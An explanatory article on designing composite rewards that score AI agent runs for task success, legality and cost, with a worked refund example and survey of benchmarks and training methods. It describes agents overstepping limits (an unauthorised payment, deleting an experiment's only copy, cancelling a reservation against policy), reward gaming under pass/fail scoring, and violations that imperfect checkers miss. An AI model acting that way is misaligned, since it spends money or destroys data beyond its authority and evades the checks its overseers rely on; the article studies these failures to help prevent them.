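# Composite rewards for agent trajectories: scoring accuracy, legality and cost

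## What a composite reward scores

A composite reward is a single number that scores one complete run of an AI agent. It combines scores for whether the agent did the task, whether it followed the rules and what resources it used. Most of these agents are language models that call tools (a database query, a payment, a shell command) and read the results. Developers use the number in training to make higher-scoring behavior more likely, and to choose between finished runs.

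### One refund, four runs

Amazon Web Services has launched agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Suppose a shop uses an agent of this kind. It may pay refunds up to a set limit on its own, but needs a supervisor's approval for larger ones. A customer requests a refund that the shop owes but that exceeds the limit. The developer runs the agent four times on this request and gets four trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and observations in one run, along with its final answer.

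| Trajectory | What the agent did | Tool calls | Refund paid | Rules kept | Pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checked the order, obtained approval, paid | 12 | yes | yes | 1 |
| B | Paid above its limit without approval | 4 | yes | no | 1 |
| C | Declined the request | 2 | no | yes | 0 |
| D | Did what it did in A, with many repeated look-ups | 30 | yes | yes | 1 |

A pass/fail test of whether the refund went through gives A, B and D the same mark. The shop would mark them differently, because in B the agent spent money without authority, and in D it used two and a half times as many calls as in A for the same result. Breaking the tie on speed alone would make the scoring worse, because B would score highest.

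Runs like B are common in tests. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. Violations included false statements to the customer and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions. If only the agent's actions are counted, GPT-5 obeyed the rules in 91% of its retail runs and Mistral-Large-3 in 50%. A language model judged the runs, and a manual check of 131 airline cases upheld about 94% of its verdicts. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. It tested the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the violations included skipped confirmations and other lapses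 much milder than an unauthorised payment.

Some hidden violations are severe. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

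Pass/fail scoring can reward such behaviour as well as overlook it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. In one, company rules forbid paying an invoice until two people have signed it off, and the agent can see that only one has. Twelve open models broke rules of this kind, written in an internal document, in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the surrounding software pressed them to continue until the task was done. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule does not explain them. A reward that checked only for completion would reward every one of these violations and none of the runs in which the agent stopped and reported back.

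Stopping is the best legal outcome in those scenarios. In the refund example, the agent could have got approval by asking for it, so C is a failure, though a harmless one. The same refusal can deserve different scores depending on whether a legal route to the goal existed.

### The three terms and the critic

A composite reward combines three measurements. The *success term*, which many papers call accuracy, measures whether the agent completed the task, or how much of it. The *legality term* records whether the agent's actions were well formed, permitted and lawful. The *cost term* penalizes the use of resources such as tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), tool calls, steps, time or money.

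These three measurements are enough to rank refund run A above D, because A equals D on success and legality and has a lower cost. Every other ranking of the runs requires a judgement. B and C both have a lower cost than A, so ranking them against A means deciding how much a missing approval or an unpaid refund counts against the saved calls. An evaluator can leave that decision to the reader. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge-engineering agents, separately reports the success rate, the rate of successes free of violations and the cost per valid success. The training methods described below need one number per trajectory, so a developer who trains on all three measurements has to combine them.

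Liu (2026), who trained an assistant for financial advisers in *ToolRLA*, writes a trajectory as the sequence τ = (T₁, A₁, O₁, …, Tₙ, Aₙ), where each T is a written thought, each A an action, and each O the observation that comes back. A scorer needs more than a bare log of tool calls and their parameters, which, as Cao and colleagues point out, does not show whether the actions conformed to the rules. To mark B down, the scorer needs to know the agent's limit and to see that no approval came before the payment.

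The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions (not the shop's refund rules), and training changes it. For a language model, the policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, given everything in the run so far. The *reward* is the number R(τ) that a finished trajectory receives.

Here, *critic* means whatever scores a finished trajectory, which may be a few lines of code, a language model acting as judge, or both. *DynaGraph* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for a scorer of task completion, legality and overhead. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning (training by reward), a critic is a second neural network, trained alongside the policy, that predicts how much reward is still to come partway through a run, such as after the fourth call in A.

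### Why the whole run gets one score

The refund shows why many developers score the whole run instead of rewarding each step as it happens. Success becomes clear only at the end, and the number of calls is a total over the run. Legality often depends on how steps relate. The payments in A and B may be the same call for the same amount, and only the earlier approval makes one of them legal. Scoring only the final answer would not be enough either. Koenigstein (2026) argues in *AgensFlow* that two runs can reach plausible outputs through very different evidence and checks. Her reward is judged quality minus penalties for tokens and retries, and it too is available only after the run ends.

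Rewards for single steps are also easy to get wrong. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) reports that naively designed per-turn rewards cut the performance of a customer-service agent trained on τ-bench by up to 14 percentage points. Even strong models struggle to judge individual steps. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model they trained for this did better, so the task may become easier.

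A single score for a run doesn't show which actions earned it, a problem called *credit assignment*. In B the agent may have looked up the order correctly before it made the forbidden payment, and a low score discourages both actions. In D a good score reinforces eighteen unnecessary calls along with the request for approval. The problem grows with the length of the run. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and notes that when the agent makes one wrong call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty.

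Training on many runs partly fixes this. The agent looks up the order in good and bad runs alike, so the credit and blame for that step roughly cancel, whereas paying without approval keeps appearing in runs that score badly. The signal is still noisy, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes to every token receiving the same signal regardless of what it contributed.

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from customer service. In one, the agent fetches an order's history when it should have fetched its status, but finds the answer there anyway and reports it correctly. The poor call can then earn credit from the good report. In the other, the agent makes the right two calls and learns that opened electronics qualify for store credit only, but tells the customer that the money can go back to the card. This wrong answer can reduce the credit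 for both correct calls. The paper's method scores the tool calls and the closing message separately and trains each part on its own score, though all the tool calls in a run still share one score. With a model of 7 billion parameters, this gained 9.15 percentage points on τ²-bench over ordinary training with the same rewards, and 1.36 and 2.53 points on two other tests.

Reading the logs more closely cannot always settle how much credit an action deserves. Zhang constructs two hypothetical worlds that produce identical logs. In one, a given action raises the expected reward by a half, and in the other, it lowers the expected reward by a half. To tell which world the agent is in, an experimenter would have to restore the situation just before the action and try an alternative.

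### How training uses the score

The first use is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a training method that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The agent attempts the same task several times, the critic scores each attempt, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group. If r₁, …, r_G are the rewards of the G trajectories, the *advantage* of trajectory i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

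the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token that the agent wrote in trajectory i receives this same advantage. Training then makes the tokens of trajectories with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

For the four refund runs, pass/fail rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so A, B and D each get an advantage of +0.58 and C gets −1.73. Training would push the agent as strongly towards the unauthorised payment as towards the approved one, and most strongly against the harmless refusal. Suppose instead that a composite critic gave made-up scores of 0.9 to A, 0 to B, 0.2 to C and 0.7 to D. The advantages would then be +1.24 for A, −1.24 for B, −0.69 for C and +0.69 for D.

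D is wasteful, but its advantage is still positive because advantage depends on the other trajectories in the group. In a group made up of D and several runs like A, D's advantage would be negative. For the same reason, the agent learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. If it had produced only A, B and D, pass/fail scoring would have given all three an advantage of zero, and the differences that matter to the shop would have had no effect on training.

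The group mean replaces the predictive network, the other kind of critic, which older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train alongside the policy. Liu estimates that this halves the memory needed. The group must be large enough for its mean to be reliable. Liu tried groups of four, eight and sixteen and chose eight, because four gave unstable estimates and sixteen took more compute for little gain. *DeepSeekMath*, whose problems needed no live tools, used groups of 64.

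The second use turns scores into preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. In its original form people did the marking. With a critic available, the higher-scoring of two trajectories for the same task becomes the one to imitate (τ_w) and the other the one to avoid (τ_l). Training minimises

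−log σ( β log [π(τ_w) / π_ref(τ_w)] − β log [π(τ_l) / π_ref(τ_l)] ).

Here π is the probability that the policy in training gives to a trajectory, and π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference. The loss falls as the better trajectory gains probability relative to the worse one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

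Four trajectories make six pairs. Pass/fail scores order only three of them (A over C, B over C and D over C), and one of those three trains the agent to prefer paying without approval over declining. The invented composite scores order all six and put B last. DPO discards the size of the gap between two scores, since a pair records only which trajectory won. Guo and colleagues drop pairs whose scores differ by less than a set margin, because a small difference may be noise in the scoring.

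A third use, best-of-N selection, leaves the policy unchanged. The agent makes several attempts, the critic scores them, and the developer keeps the best. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one verifier both as a training signal and to pick among finished runs. Rahman and colleagues raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2% by selecting with their trained verifier, though the same method added only 2.4 points on the software benchmark SWE-bench. Extra attempts help only if the scorer can tell real successes from plausible failures, as *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) found when it compared judges on the same pools of stored runs. Selection also cannot undo an attempt's effects. If the agent made all four refund attempts on the live payment system, keeping A would not bring back the money that went out in B, so the attempts have to run in a sandbox, a copy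 of the system where actions have no outside effect.

All three uses push towards whatever the critic measures. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, such as a completed payment in the database for a properly handled refund. *Reward gaming* is raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer meant it to measure, or while harming it. B is an example under pass/fail scoring, and new reward terms bring new proxies. *Customer-Agent* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about long shopping histories. To encourage exploration, it gives a run with a wrong answer some reward for each tool call that executes. An agent could collect that reward with pointless calls, so the formula caps it.

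## Scoring task success and legality

The reliability of the success term depends on the test behind it. When a task changes a database or a file, code can check the result. For other tasks, the critic has to use a weaker test, such as comparing the output with a reference answer or having a language model grade it.

### Inspecting the result

For the refund, the most reliable test is to check in the shop's database after the run that the right amount went to the right customer. An agent that only tells the customer the money is on its way fails this test. τ²-bench uses this method, with code that compares the database after each run with the correct final state for that task. Someone has to prepare that state in advance. As Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a deployed service has no record of how each request should end, so the method suits training and testing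 better than live monitoring.

For the many tasks that only ask for information and change nothing, a critic can check what the agent did along the way. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), an agent first solves a task with real online tools. A language model then turns the recorded run into a checklist of effects that any correct run must produce. In a task that compares Apple, Microsoft and Google, the recorded run fetched a year of share prices with one tool, but the checklist also accepts a second tool that returns the same prices. Code checks runs against this list and never compares the final answer with a reference.

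Kamiński and colleagues compared 975 human verdicts on one model's runs with the automatic verdicts. The reviewers confirmed 488 of the 514 automatic passes, but they would also have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the code failed. A pass from this check is therefore much more reliable than a fail. Some wrong fails occur because the code replays recorded tool results to give every model the same conditions, so a call that the recorded run never made returns an error. Used as a training reward, such a check would push the agent away from working routes that are missing from the recording.

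### Comparing with a reference

When a task asks for information, the critic can also compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, but the reference may be wrong or out of date. Reviewers of DynamicMCPBench found 99% of its questions valid but only 79% of its reference answers fully correct. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded calls on the live tools, only a third of the completed calls returned the same result. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids outdated references by running a validated plan at the same time as the agent to produce the reference answer. Revising the plans for its 101 tasks took experts about 120 hours.

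The comparison can also cover the agent's tool calls. In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score whether an agent chose the same tools as a reference run, filled in their arguments correctly and, where order matters, called them in the same order. They removed duplicate tools to make this fair. Outside a benchmark, agents often have several good ways to look something up, and this method penalizes all but the one in the reference run.

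That makes a poor match hard to interpret. *GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma et al., 2026) tested models on disaster analysis, such as finding a road out of a flooded area from satellite images. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly but matched the reference sequence of tools in only 21% of runs. Hasan and colleagues conclude that correct answers often came despite the tool use. But GPT-5.5 scored 96% on choosing the right tool at individual steps, so some of the mismatches may have been sound alternatives. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for all these scores, including its own.

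### Partial credit

When every run in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from pass/fail scores. Partial credit, such as the fraction of checks that a run passes, separates a near miss from a run that made little progress. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) breaks computer tasks into subgoals and has a language model decide at each step which ones the agent advanced or completed. Yin and colleagues score runs from 1 to 5 and count only a 5 as success. By that standard, the open model Qwen3-235B solved 23% of their tasks, while its average score, rescaled to 0–100%, was 43%.

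Those two figures differ by the credit given for unfinished work. Suppose the critic gives the refund agent a quarter of a point each for finding the order, confirming that the shop owes the money, obtaining approval and paying. An agent that does the first three and stops earns 0.75, even though the customer gets no refund.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, give less credit for tool use than for the answer. They train a 4-billion-parameter model to search a large library for tools and call several at once. A run earns up to 0.1 for finding the tools that a reference run used, up to 0.4 for calling them successfully, and up to 1.5 for the answer. The two smaller rewards give the agent something to learn from while its answers are still bad, but Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards don't measure whether the agent completed the task.

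### Evidence for the answer

A critic with no reference answer can split the agent's answer into factual statements and check whether the tool results support each one. If they support eight statements out of ten, the answer scores 0.8. This catches invented facts, but an answer that makes one supported statement and leaves the rest of the question unanswered scores 1.

ParaAgent therefore combines support with two other verdicts. A language model reads the task, the tool results and the final answer, and judges three things:

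- *Quality*: the answer supplies everything the user asked for, in correct and usable form.
- *Faithfulness*: the tool results support every claim that the answer presents as coming from them.
- *Utility*: the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, whatever the answer made of them.

The judge can reply yes, partial or no, and only a yes counts. The answer reward depends on the combination.

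| Enough evidence? | The answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | complete and faithful | 1.5 |
| yes | faithful but incomplete | 0.5 |
| no | complete and faithful | 0.5 |
| yes | unfaithful | 0 |
| no | incomplete, unfaithful or both | −0.5 |

If a user asks for today's exchange rate and the agent gives a plausible figure without looking it up, the reward is −0.5, even if the figure is right. The judge has access only to the run, so it can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, and giving the guess full reward would teach the agent to skip the look-up.

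The scheme treats honest failure harshly. If the tools break down and the agent says so, it gets −0.5, because the answer is faithful but incomplete and the evidence is missing. If it invents an answer instead, it gets the same score when the judge notices and a higher one when the judge doesn't. An agent whose tools have failed therefore loses nothing by inventing an answer and may gain. The judge's mistakes are common enough to matter. On 100 human-labeled runs, it agreed with the labels on 89% of quality verdicts, 83% of faithfulness verdicts and 81% of utility verdicts. Yue and colleagues assume that every task can be completed, which makes a report of failure look like a lack of effort. A developer whose tools do fail should score an honest report of failure above an invented answer.

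### Language-model judges

A judge's reliability depends heavily on what the developer asks it. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone assistants, the judge checked each run against one specific criterion at a time and agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time. Im asked judges for a verdict on whole customer-service conversations. The main judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of 2,160 runs, but it agreed with τ²-bench's database check on only 56.2%, so it often measured something other than what the check measures.

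In one of Im's examples, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The database check fails the run because the reservation is gone, but the judge passes it. One possible remedy is to show the judge what changed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the judge receives a list of database changes along with the criteria for completing the task.

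A judge's errors also affect the agent trained on its scores. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 expert-labeled phone-agent runs, then used judges to provide the reward in training. Agents performed better when trained with judges that had done better on the labeled runs.

Judges may also favor longer runs. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes testing for this without human labels by damaging a good run in a known way and asking the judge which version is better. The nine kinds of damage include a wrong argument, a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a missing step, and extra steps that repeat earlier ones. The *trajectory-length bias* is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the run with the repeated steps. A judge with a strong bias would rank refund run D above A.

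KC's published numbers come from the same test on written answers, with one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences to the original in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). The order of the answers mattered more. When KC swapped them, the judge chose the same answer in 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. These rates may not hold for trajectories or for stronger judges, but they are a reason to run the trajectory tests on any judge that will choose between runs, and to show it each pair in both orders.

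### Three senses of legality

Refund run B passes even a database check, because its payment looks the same in the database as run A's. Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), cited by Im, found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data in τ²-bench's airline tasks broke policy even though the final state was correct. ParaAgent instructs its judge to ignore legality. The legality term therefore needs its own tests. "Legal" can mean that an action is well formed, permitted or lawful.

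A tool call is **well formed** if the tool exists and the call supplies the arguments it needs in the right format. Code can check all of this. Most malformed calls fail anyway, but an explicit reward for good form can still help. Yue and colleagues reward each step for correct formatting and for planning when a plan is due. When they removed that reward, success fell from 49.7% to 44.2% on the benchmark ToolBench and from 24% to 14% on API-Bank, which has only 50 tasks. However, a well-formed call can still contain the wrong values. In GeoDisaster, a team of agents without special training scored 95% on naming the arguments of its calls correctly but only 63% on giving them the right values.

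An action is **permitted** if it stays within the operator's policy and the user's limits. Some of these rules are easy to code, such as "no payment above the limit without prior approval". Others require judgement, for example about whether a customer's reason for a late return counts as exceptional.

A crude code check can catch forbidden changes that a judge misses. Im compared whether each task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. This caught all 11 runs in which human annotators confirmed a forbidden change. The main judge passed at least 10 of those runs, and a stronger judge passed 6. But the check relies on the benchmark's own notes about which tasks call for a change, and it would miss refund run B, because that task calls for a payment and the agent makes one.

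An action is **lawful** if it complies with the law, whether or not the operator permits it. Run B may be lawful because the shop owes the customer the money, even though the shop did not permit it. If the shop told its agent to refuse refunds that consumer law requires, each refusal would be permitted but unlawful.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey the law. It focuses on actions that would be illegal if a human performed them, so it doesn't need to settle whether an AI system can itself break a law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power, and that agents must obey it even when instructed to break it. In a critical reply, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) reads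 the proposal as placing legal compliance above an agent's other objectives. A reward that let enough task success make up for a crime would not meet that standard.

The practical difficulty for a critic is turning law into tests. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early statement of the idea that AI should follow the law, requires only compliance with a defined set of laws, so the developer has to choose the set. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers six areas of EU law, including data protection and consumer protection. It gives agents harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, and code compares the arguments of their tool calls with a list based on specific legal provisions. The seven models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of runs. Adding the text of the law to the instructions for the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash,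 made little difference.

To keep the check automatic, Lichkovski and colleagues mostly limited arguments to fixed options and yes/no values. Much of the law can't be checked this way. Deciding whether a product description misleads, or whether a summary copies too much of its source, takes judgement, and using a language model as the judge adds its errors to the score. Legality still needs to be scored, because agents may neglect it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which tests agents on US law, reports that they tend to put task performance ahead of legal constraints.

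### Contracts and forbidden actions

Once code can test a rule, the developer has to decide where in the run to apply it. Hasan and colleagues apply their rules at every step. In their system, one agent coordinates three specialists, and each assignment comes with a contract. The contract states the subgoal, the context, the output's type and format, the evidence it must rest on, and the conditions for completion or failure. The specialist chooses the tool.

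Code then runs a set of checks on the step. If the specialist fails k of n checks, the step scores

1 − k/n,

and a separate flag records whether the action broke the contract at all. A specialist's score for the run is the sum of its step scores.

Every check has the same weight, so an unapproved payment that passed four out of five checks would score 0.8. Summing the step scores also favors longer runs. A specialist that takes ten perfect steps earns 10, while one that does the same job in four earns 4. Hasan and colleagues subtract a penalty for long runs, which works against this.

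Imitating corrected examples raised the rate at which the agents satisfied the contracts from 18% to 88%. Reinforcement learning with the contract score in its reward then raised that rate to 89% and answer accuracy from 82% to 90%.

DynamicMCPBench applies its rules to the whole run. A task can list effects that must not occur, such as deleting data or writing to the wrong place. Kamiński and colleagues call these minefields. If any of them occurs, the agent fails the task, no matter how many of the required effects it produced. One of the benchmark's 15 categories combines read-only tasks with tools that could destroy something, to give the agent a chance to go wrong.

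A list like this covers only the harms its author foresaw. To forbid the deletion of the experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, the list's author would have had to foresee the disk filling up. A general rule, such as "delete nothing that you did not create", covers more cases but requires the critic to know who created what.

### What to count

Lichkovski and colleagues give each run a 0 if it contains any unlawful argument and a 1 otherwise. This score is simple and hard to dispute, but violations after the first don't lower it further. Counting violations fixes this, but it penalises three skipped confirmations more than one unauthorised payment.

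The share of steps that were legal is worse than either, because an agent can raise it by adding harmless steps. One of the four calls in refund run B was forbidden, so its share was 75%. Another 26 look-ups would raise that to 97%, but the shop would still have lost control of the same amount of money.

Grading violations by severity addresses most of this. A developer might deduct 1 point for a skipped confirmation and 10 for an unauthorised payment, and fail the run for destroying data. Someone has to justify those numbers, but counting all violations equally is also a judgement about their severity.

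Scoring each step gives the agent more precise feedback on what it did wrong, but the checker still needs the run's history to distinguish the payment in A from the one in B. Some violations don't belong to any step. For example, if the rules require the agent to tell the customer about a fee, the checker can't be sure the agent has failed to do so until the run ends.

A list of forbidden actions can't catch omissions, so the critic also needs a list of required actions, with their order where it matters. DynamicMCPBench has a checklist that can require one effect to come before another. For the refund, the list would require an approval before the payment. The developer also has to avoid penalizing the same fault twice. In run C, the agent refuses to pay money that the shop owes, which the success term already records, so a legality penalty makes sense only if the refusal also broke a rule.

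### Missed violations and false alarms

No checker catches everything, and the penalty has to allow for that. Suppose that breaking a rule gains the agent G in reward, perhaps because it saves several calls. The checker catches a share q of violations, and each one it catches costs P. On average a violation changes the reward by

G − qP,

so training discourages violations only if qP is greater than G. With G = 3, q = 0.2 and P = 10, the expected penalty is 2 and the violation still pays, by 1 on average. The penalty looks more than three times as large as the gain, and the agent nevertheless learns to break the rule. P would have to exceed 15.

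Im's results give an idea of realistic values for q. The stronger judge caught 5 of the 11 forbidden changes, or 45%, so with G = 3 the penalty would have to exceed 6.6. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 17% to 77%, so the necessary penalty could be anywhere between 4 and 18. The main judge caught at most one of the changes. At a rate of one in 11, the penalty would have to exceed 33, and at a rate of zero, no penalty would be enough.

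The formula also assumes that a single q describes every violation, which is optimistic. A q of 0.45 may be an average over one kind of violation that the judge nearly always catches and another that it never catches. Training then steers the agent towards the second kind, for which q is zero. Running the judge again adds little, because a judge that gives the same verdict 98.2% of the time will mostly miss the same violations. Adding a different sort of check, such as a few lines of code that look for the approval, does more good than a larger penalty.

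A larger penalty also makes false alarms more expensive. When Im gave the stronger judge the airline's and the shop's policies to read, it caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also failed most of the runs that were in fact correct. Suppose that completing the task legally earns S, that the checker wrongly flags a share f of legal runs, and that refusing the task earns 0 and never triggers an alarm. The average rewards are then:

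- S − fP for completing the task legally
- S + G − qP for completing it with a violation
- 0 for refusing

Legal completion comes out ahead of the violation only if P is greater than G/(q − f), and ahead of refusal only if P is less than S/f. With G = 3 and q = 0.2 as before, and S = 5, the penalty has to fall in this range:

| Legal runs wrongly flagged (f) | P must be more than | P must be less than |
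|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | no limit |
| 5% | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 30 | 50 |
| 15% | 60 | 33 |

In the last row no penalty works, because one large enough to stop the violations also makes refusing score better than doing the job properly, and the agent learns to turn customers away. With these numbers, once the checker flags more than 12.5% of legal runs, no choice of P will teach the agent to do the task legally, and the developer has to improve the checker.

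## Scoring cost

Refund run A made 12 calls and run D made 30. To write a cost term that ranks A above D, a developer has to decide what to count, what to compare the count with, and how the penalty grows.

### What to count

The usual units are tokens, tool calls, turns, time and money, and each leaves something out. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski et al., 2026) trains agents to keep to budgets in several of these units. Its token count covers everything the model writes, including its reasoning, but not the task instructions or tool replies. If an agent loads a shop's whole order history into its context, that text isn't counted, although the operator pays for the model to read it. This omission matters more as runs get longer. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), long-running agents have made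 language model workloads increasingly input-heavy.

Tool calls are easy to count, but one may be a free look-up and another a paid search. Lamb and colleagues count every call as one unit, even one that only fetches a tool's documentation. A turn, or step, is one message from the model and the response to it, and can contain several calls.

Time matters to a customer who is waiting, but the measured time of a run also depends on how busy the servers were. To avoid this problem when training teams of agents that work in parallel, DeepSeek calculates a time for each run from the number of tokens read and written, at fixed speeds, plus the measured running time of the tools. The penalty depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that had to wait for one another. If two agents work side by side for five and three minutes, and a lead agent then needs one minute to merge their results,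 the critical path is six minutes, although the team did nine minutes of work. This encourages useful parallel work, but an extra agent that finishes before the slowest one adds nothing to the penalty, however many tokens it uses.

Money puts all of these on one scale:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written) + tool fees.

Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls the cost of using a model through its API a useful practical measure, but notes that it depends on the provider's pricing. Because prices change, an agent trained on this year's prices may economise on the wrong thing next year.

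### What to compare it with

A raw count of calls is hard to interpret without a standard, since thirty calls is wasteful for a refund but modest for a month's bookkeeping. The crudest standard is a fixed cap for every task. Lamb and colleagues describe such a cap in DAPO, a training method for single long answers. The penalty is zero up to a threshold length, then grows linearly to −1 at the maximum length.

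A stated budget B can differ from run to run. The critic divides the run's cost C by the budget, c = C/B, so c = 1 means the agent used exactly its budget, whatever the unit. Lamb and colleagues put the budget in the agent's instructions and report what remains after every turn. To choose budgets, they first trained an agent on success alone and measured the cost of its runs. They then set budgets between the 1st and 90th percentiles of those costs, which for the larger of their two models meant 10 to 29 steps.

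A reference solution gives each task its own standard without a set budget. If run A is the reference for the refund, D's excess is 18 calls. But the reference may itself be wasteful, and an agent that is penalized only for its excess earns no extra reward for improving on it.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, compare each run with the cheapest success found so far, an approximation for which they cite Wang and colleagues (2025). Their tool-use score is

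exp(−α(N − N*)),

where N is the number of calls in the run, N* is the smallest number in any successful run of the same task, and α sets the severity. As training continues, N* can only fall, and it settles once cheaper successes become rare.

With α = 0.1 and run A as the successful run with the fewest calls, A scores 1 and D scores 0.17. If the critic checks only that the money arrived, B also counts as a success. B took four calls, so N* drops to 4. A's score falls to 0.45 because it made eight more calls, some of them to get approval. N* never rises again, so one illegal shortcut would lower the score of every later legal run, and for this reason only successes that followed the rules should set N*.

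### How the penalty grows

The table below gives the reward for a successful run that costs half the budget, the full budget or twice the budget, if success is worth 1 before the penalty. Lamb and colleagues tested versions of all these penalty shapes except the logarithmic one, which is scaled here to equal the linear penalty when the cost equals the budget. As before, σ is the logistic function.

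| Shape | Penalty for a successful run | Half | Exactly | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | c/2, up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Linear above the budget | (c − 1)/2 when c > 1, up to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Step | 1 when c > 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic | ½ log₂(1 + c) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Exponential above the budget | 1 − exp(−2(c − 1)) when c > 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

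What the agent learns depends on the penalty for one more call. With a budget of 20 calls, the linear penalty subtracts 0.025 for each call up to the fortieth, where it reaches its maximum. Until then, another look-up is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. This applies from the first call, so the agent has a reason to skip a slightly useful check even when it has plenty of budget left. The version that starts at the budget subtracts nothing for the first 20 calls and then the same 0.025 per call, which suits a user who has already paid for the allowance.

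With a step-function penalty and a budget of 20 calls, the 21st call lowers the reward by 1, the whole value of the task. No other call changes the penalty, so an agent that has exceeded the budget gains nothing by stopping.

A sigmoid penalty smooths out the step. Near the budget, each call adds as much to it as to the linear penalty, but at the start of the run and at twice the budget, each call adds less than half as much. The logarithmic penalty, which DynaGraph uses, adds the most for the first call (0.035) and steadily less for later calls (0.012 for the fortieth). It is useful when costs vary by factors of ten or a hundred, but it does the least to discourage a run that is already far too long.

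The exponential penalty removes 18% of the remaining reward for every two calls over the budget. A failed run has no reward, so this penalty doesn't change its score. The linear penalty subtracts as much from a failed run as from a successful one. When every run in a group fails, the linear penalty gives the highest score to the run with the fewest calls, and training teaches the agent to give up sooner. Under the exponential penalty, every run in such a group scores 0, and the agent learns nothing from it.

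### Prices for different levels of effort

Not every user wants the same economy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes an effort level b between 1 and 100 in its instructions. In training, DeepSeek gave that number its meaning by varying the price of reasoning. A run with ℓ reasoning tokens incurs the penalty

min{C_max, k(b) · ℓ/L}, where k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ).

Here L is a reference length, C_max is the largest possible deduction, and k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training. The penalty is linear in tokens, and its rate falls exponentially as effort rises. If b_min and τ were both 25, for example, the rates at levels 50, 75 and 100 would be 37%, 14% and 5% of the rate at level 25. The critic compares a run only with other runs on the same task at the same level, so a long run at high effort is never compared with a short one at low effort.

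*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* justifies this schedule with a marginal argument. The agent should continue reasoning until the next token costs as much as it adds to the probability of success, p(ℓ):

p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L.

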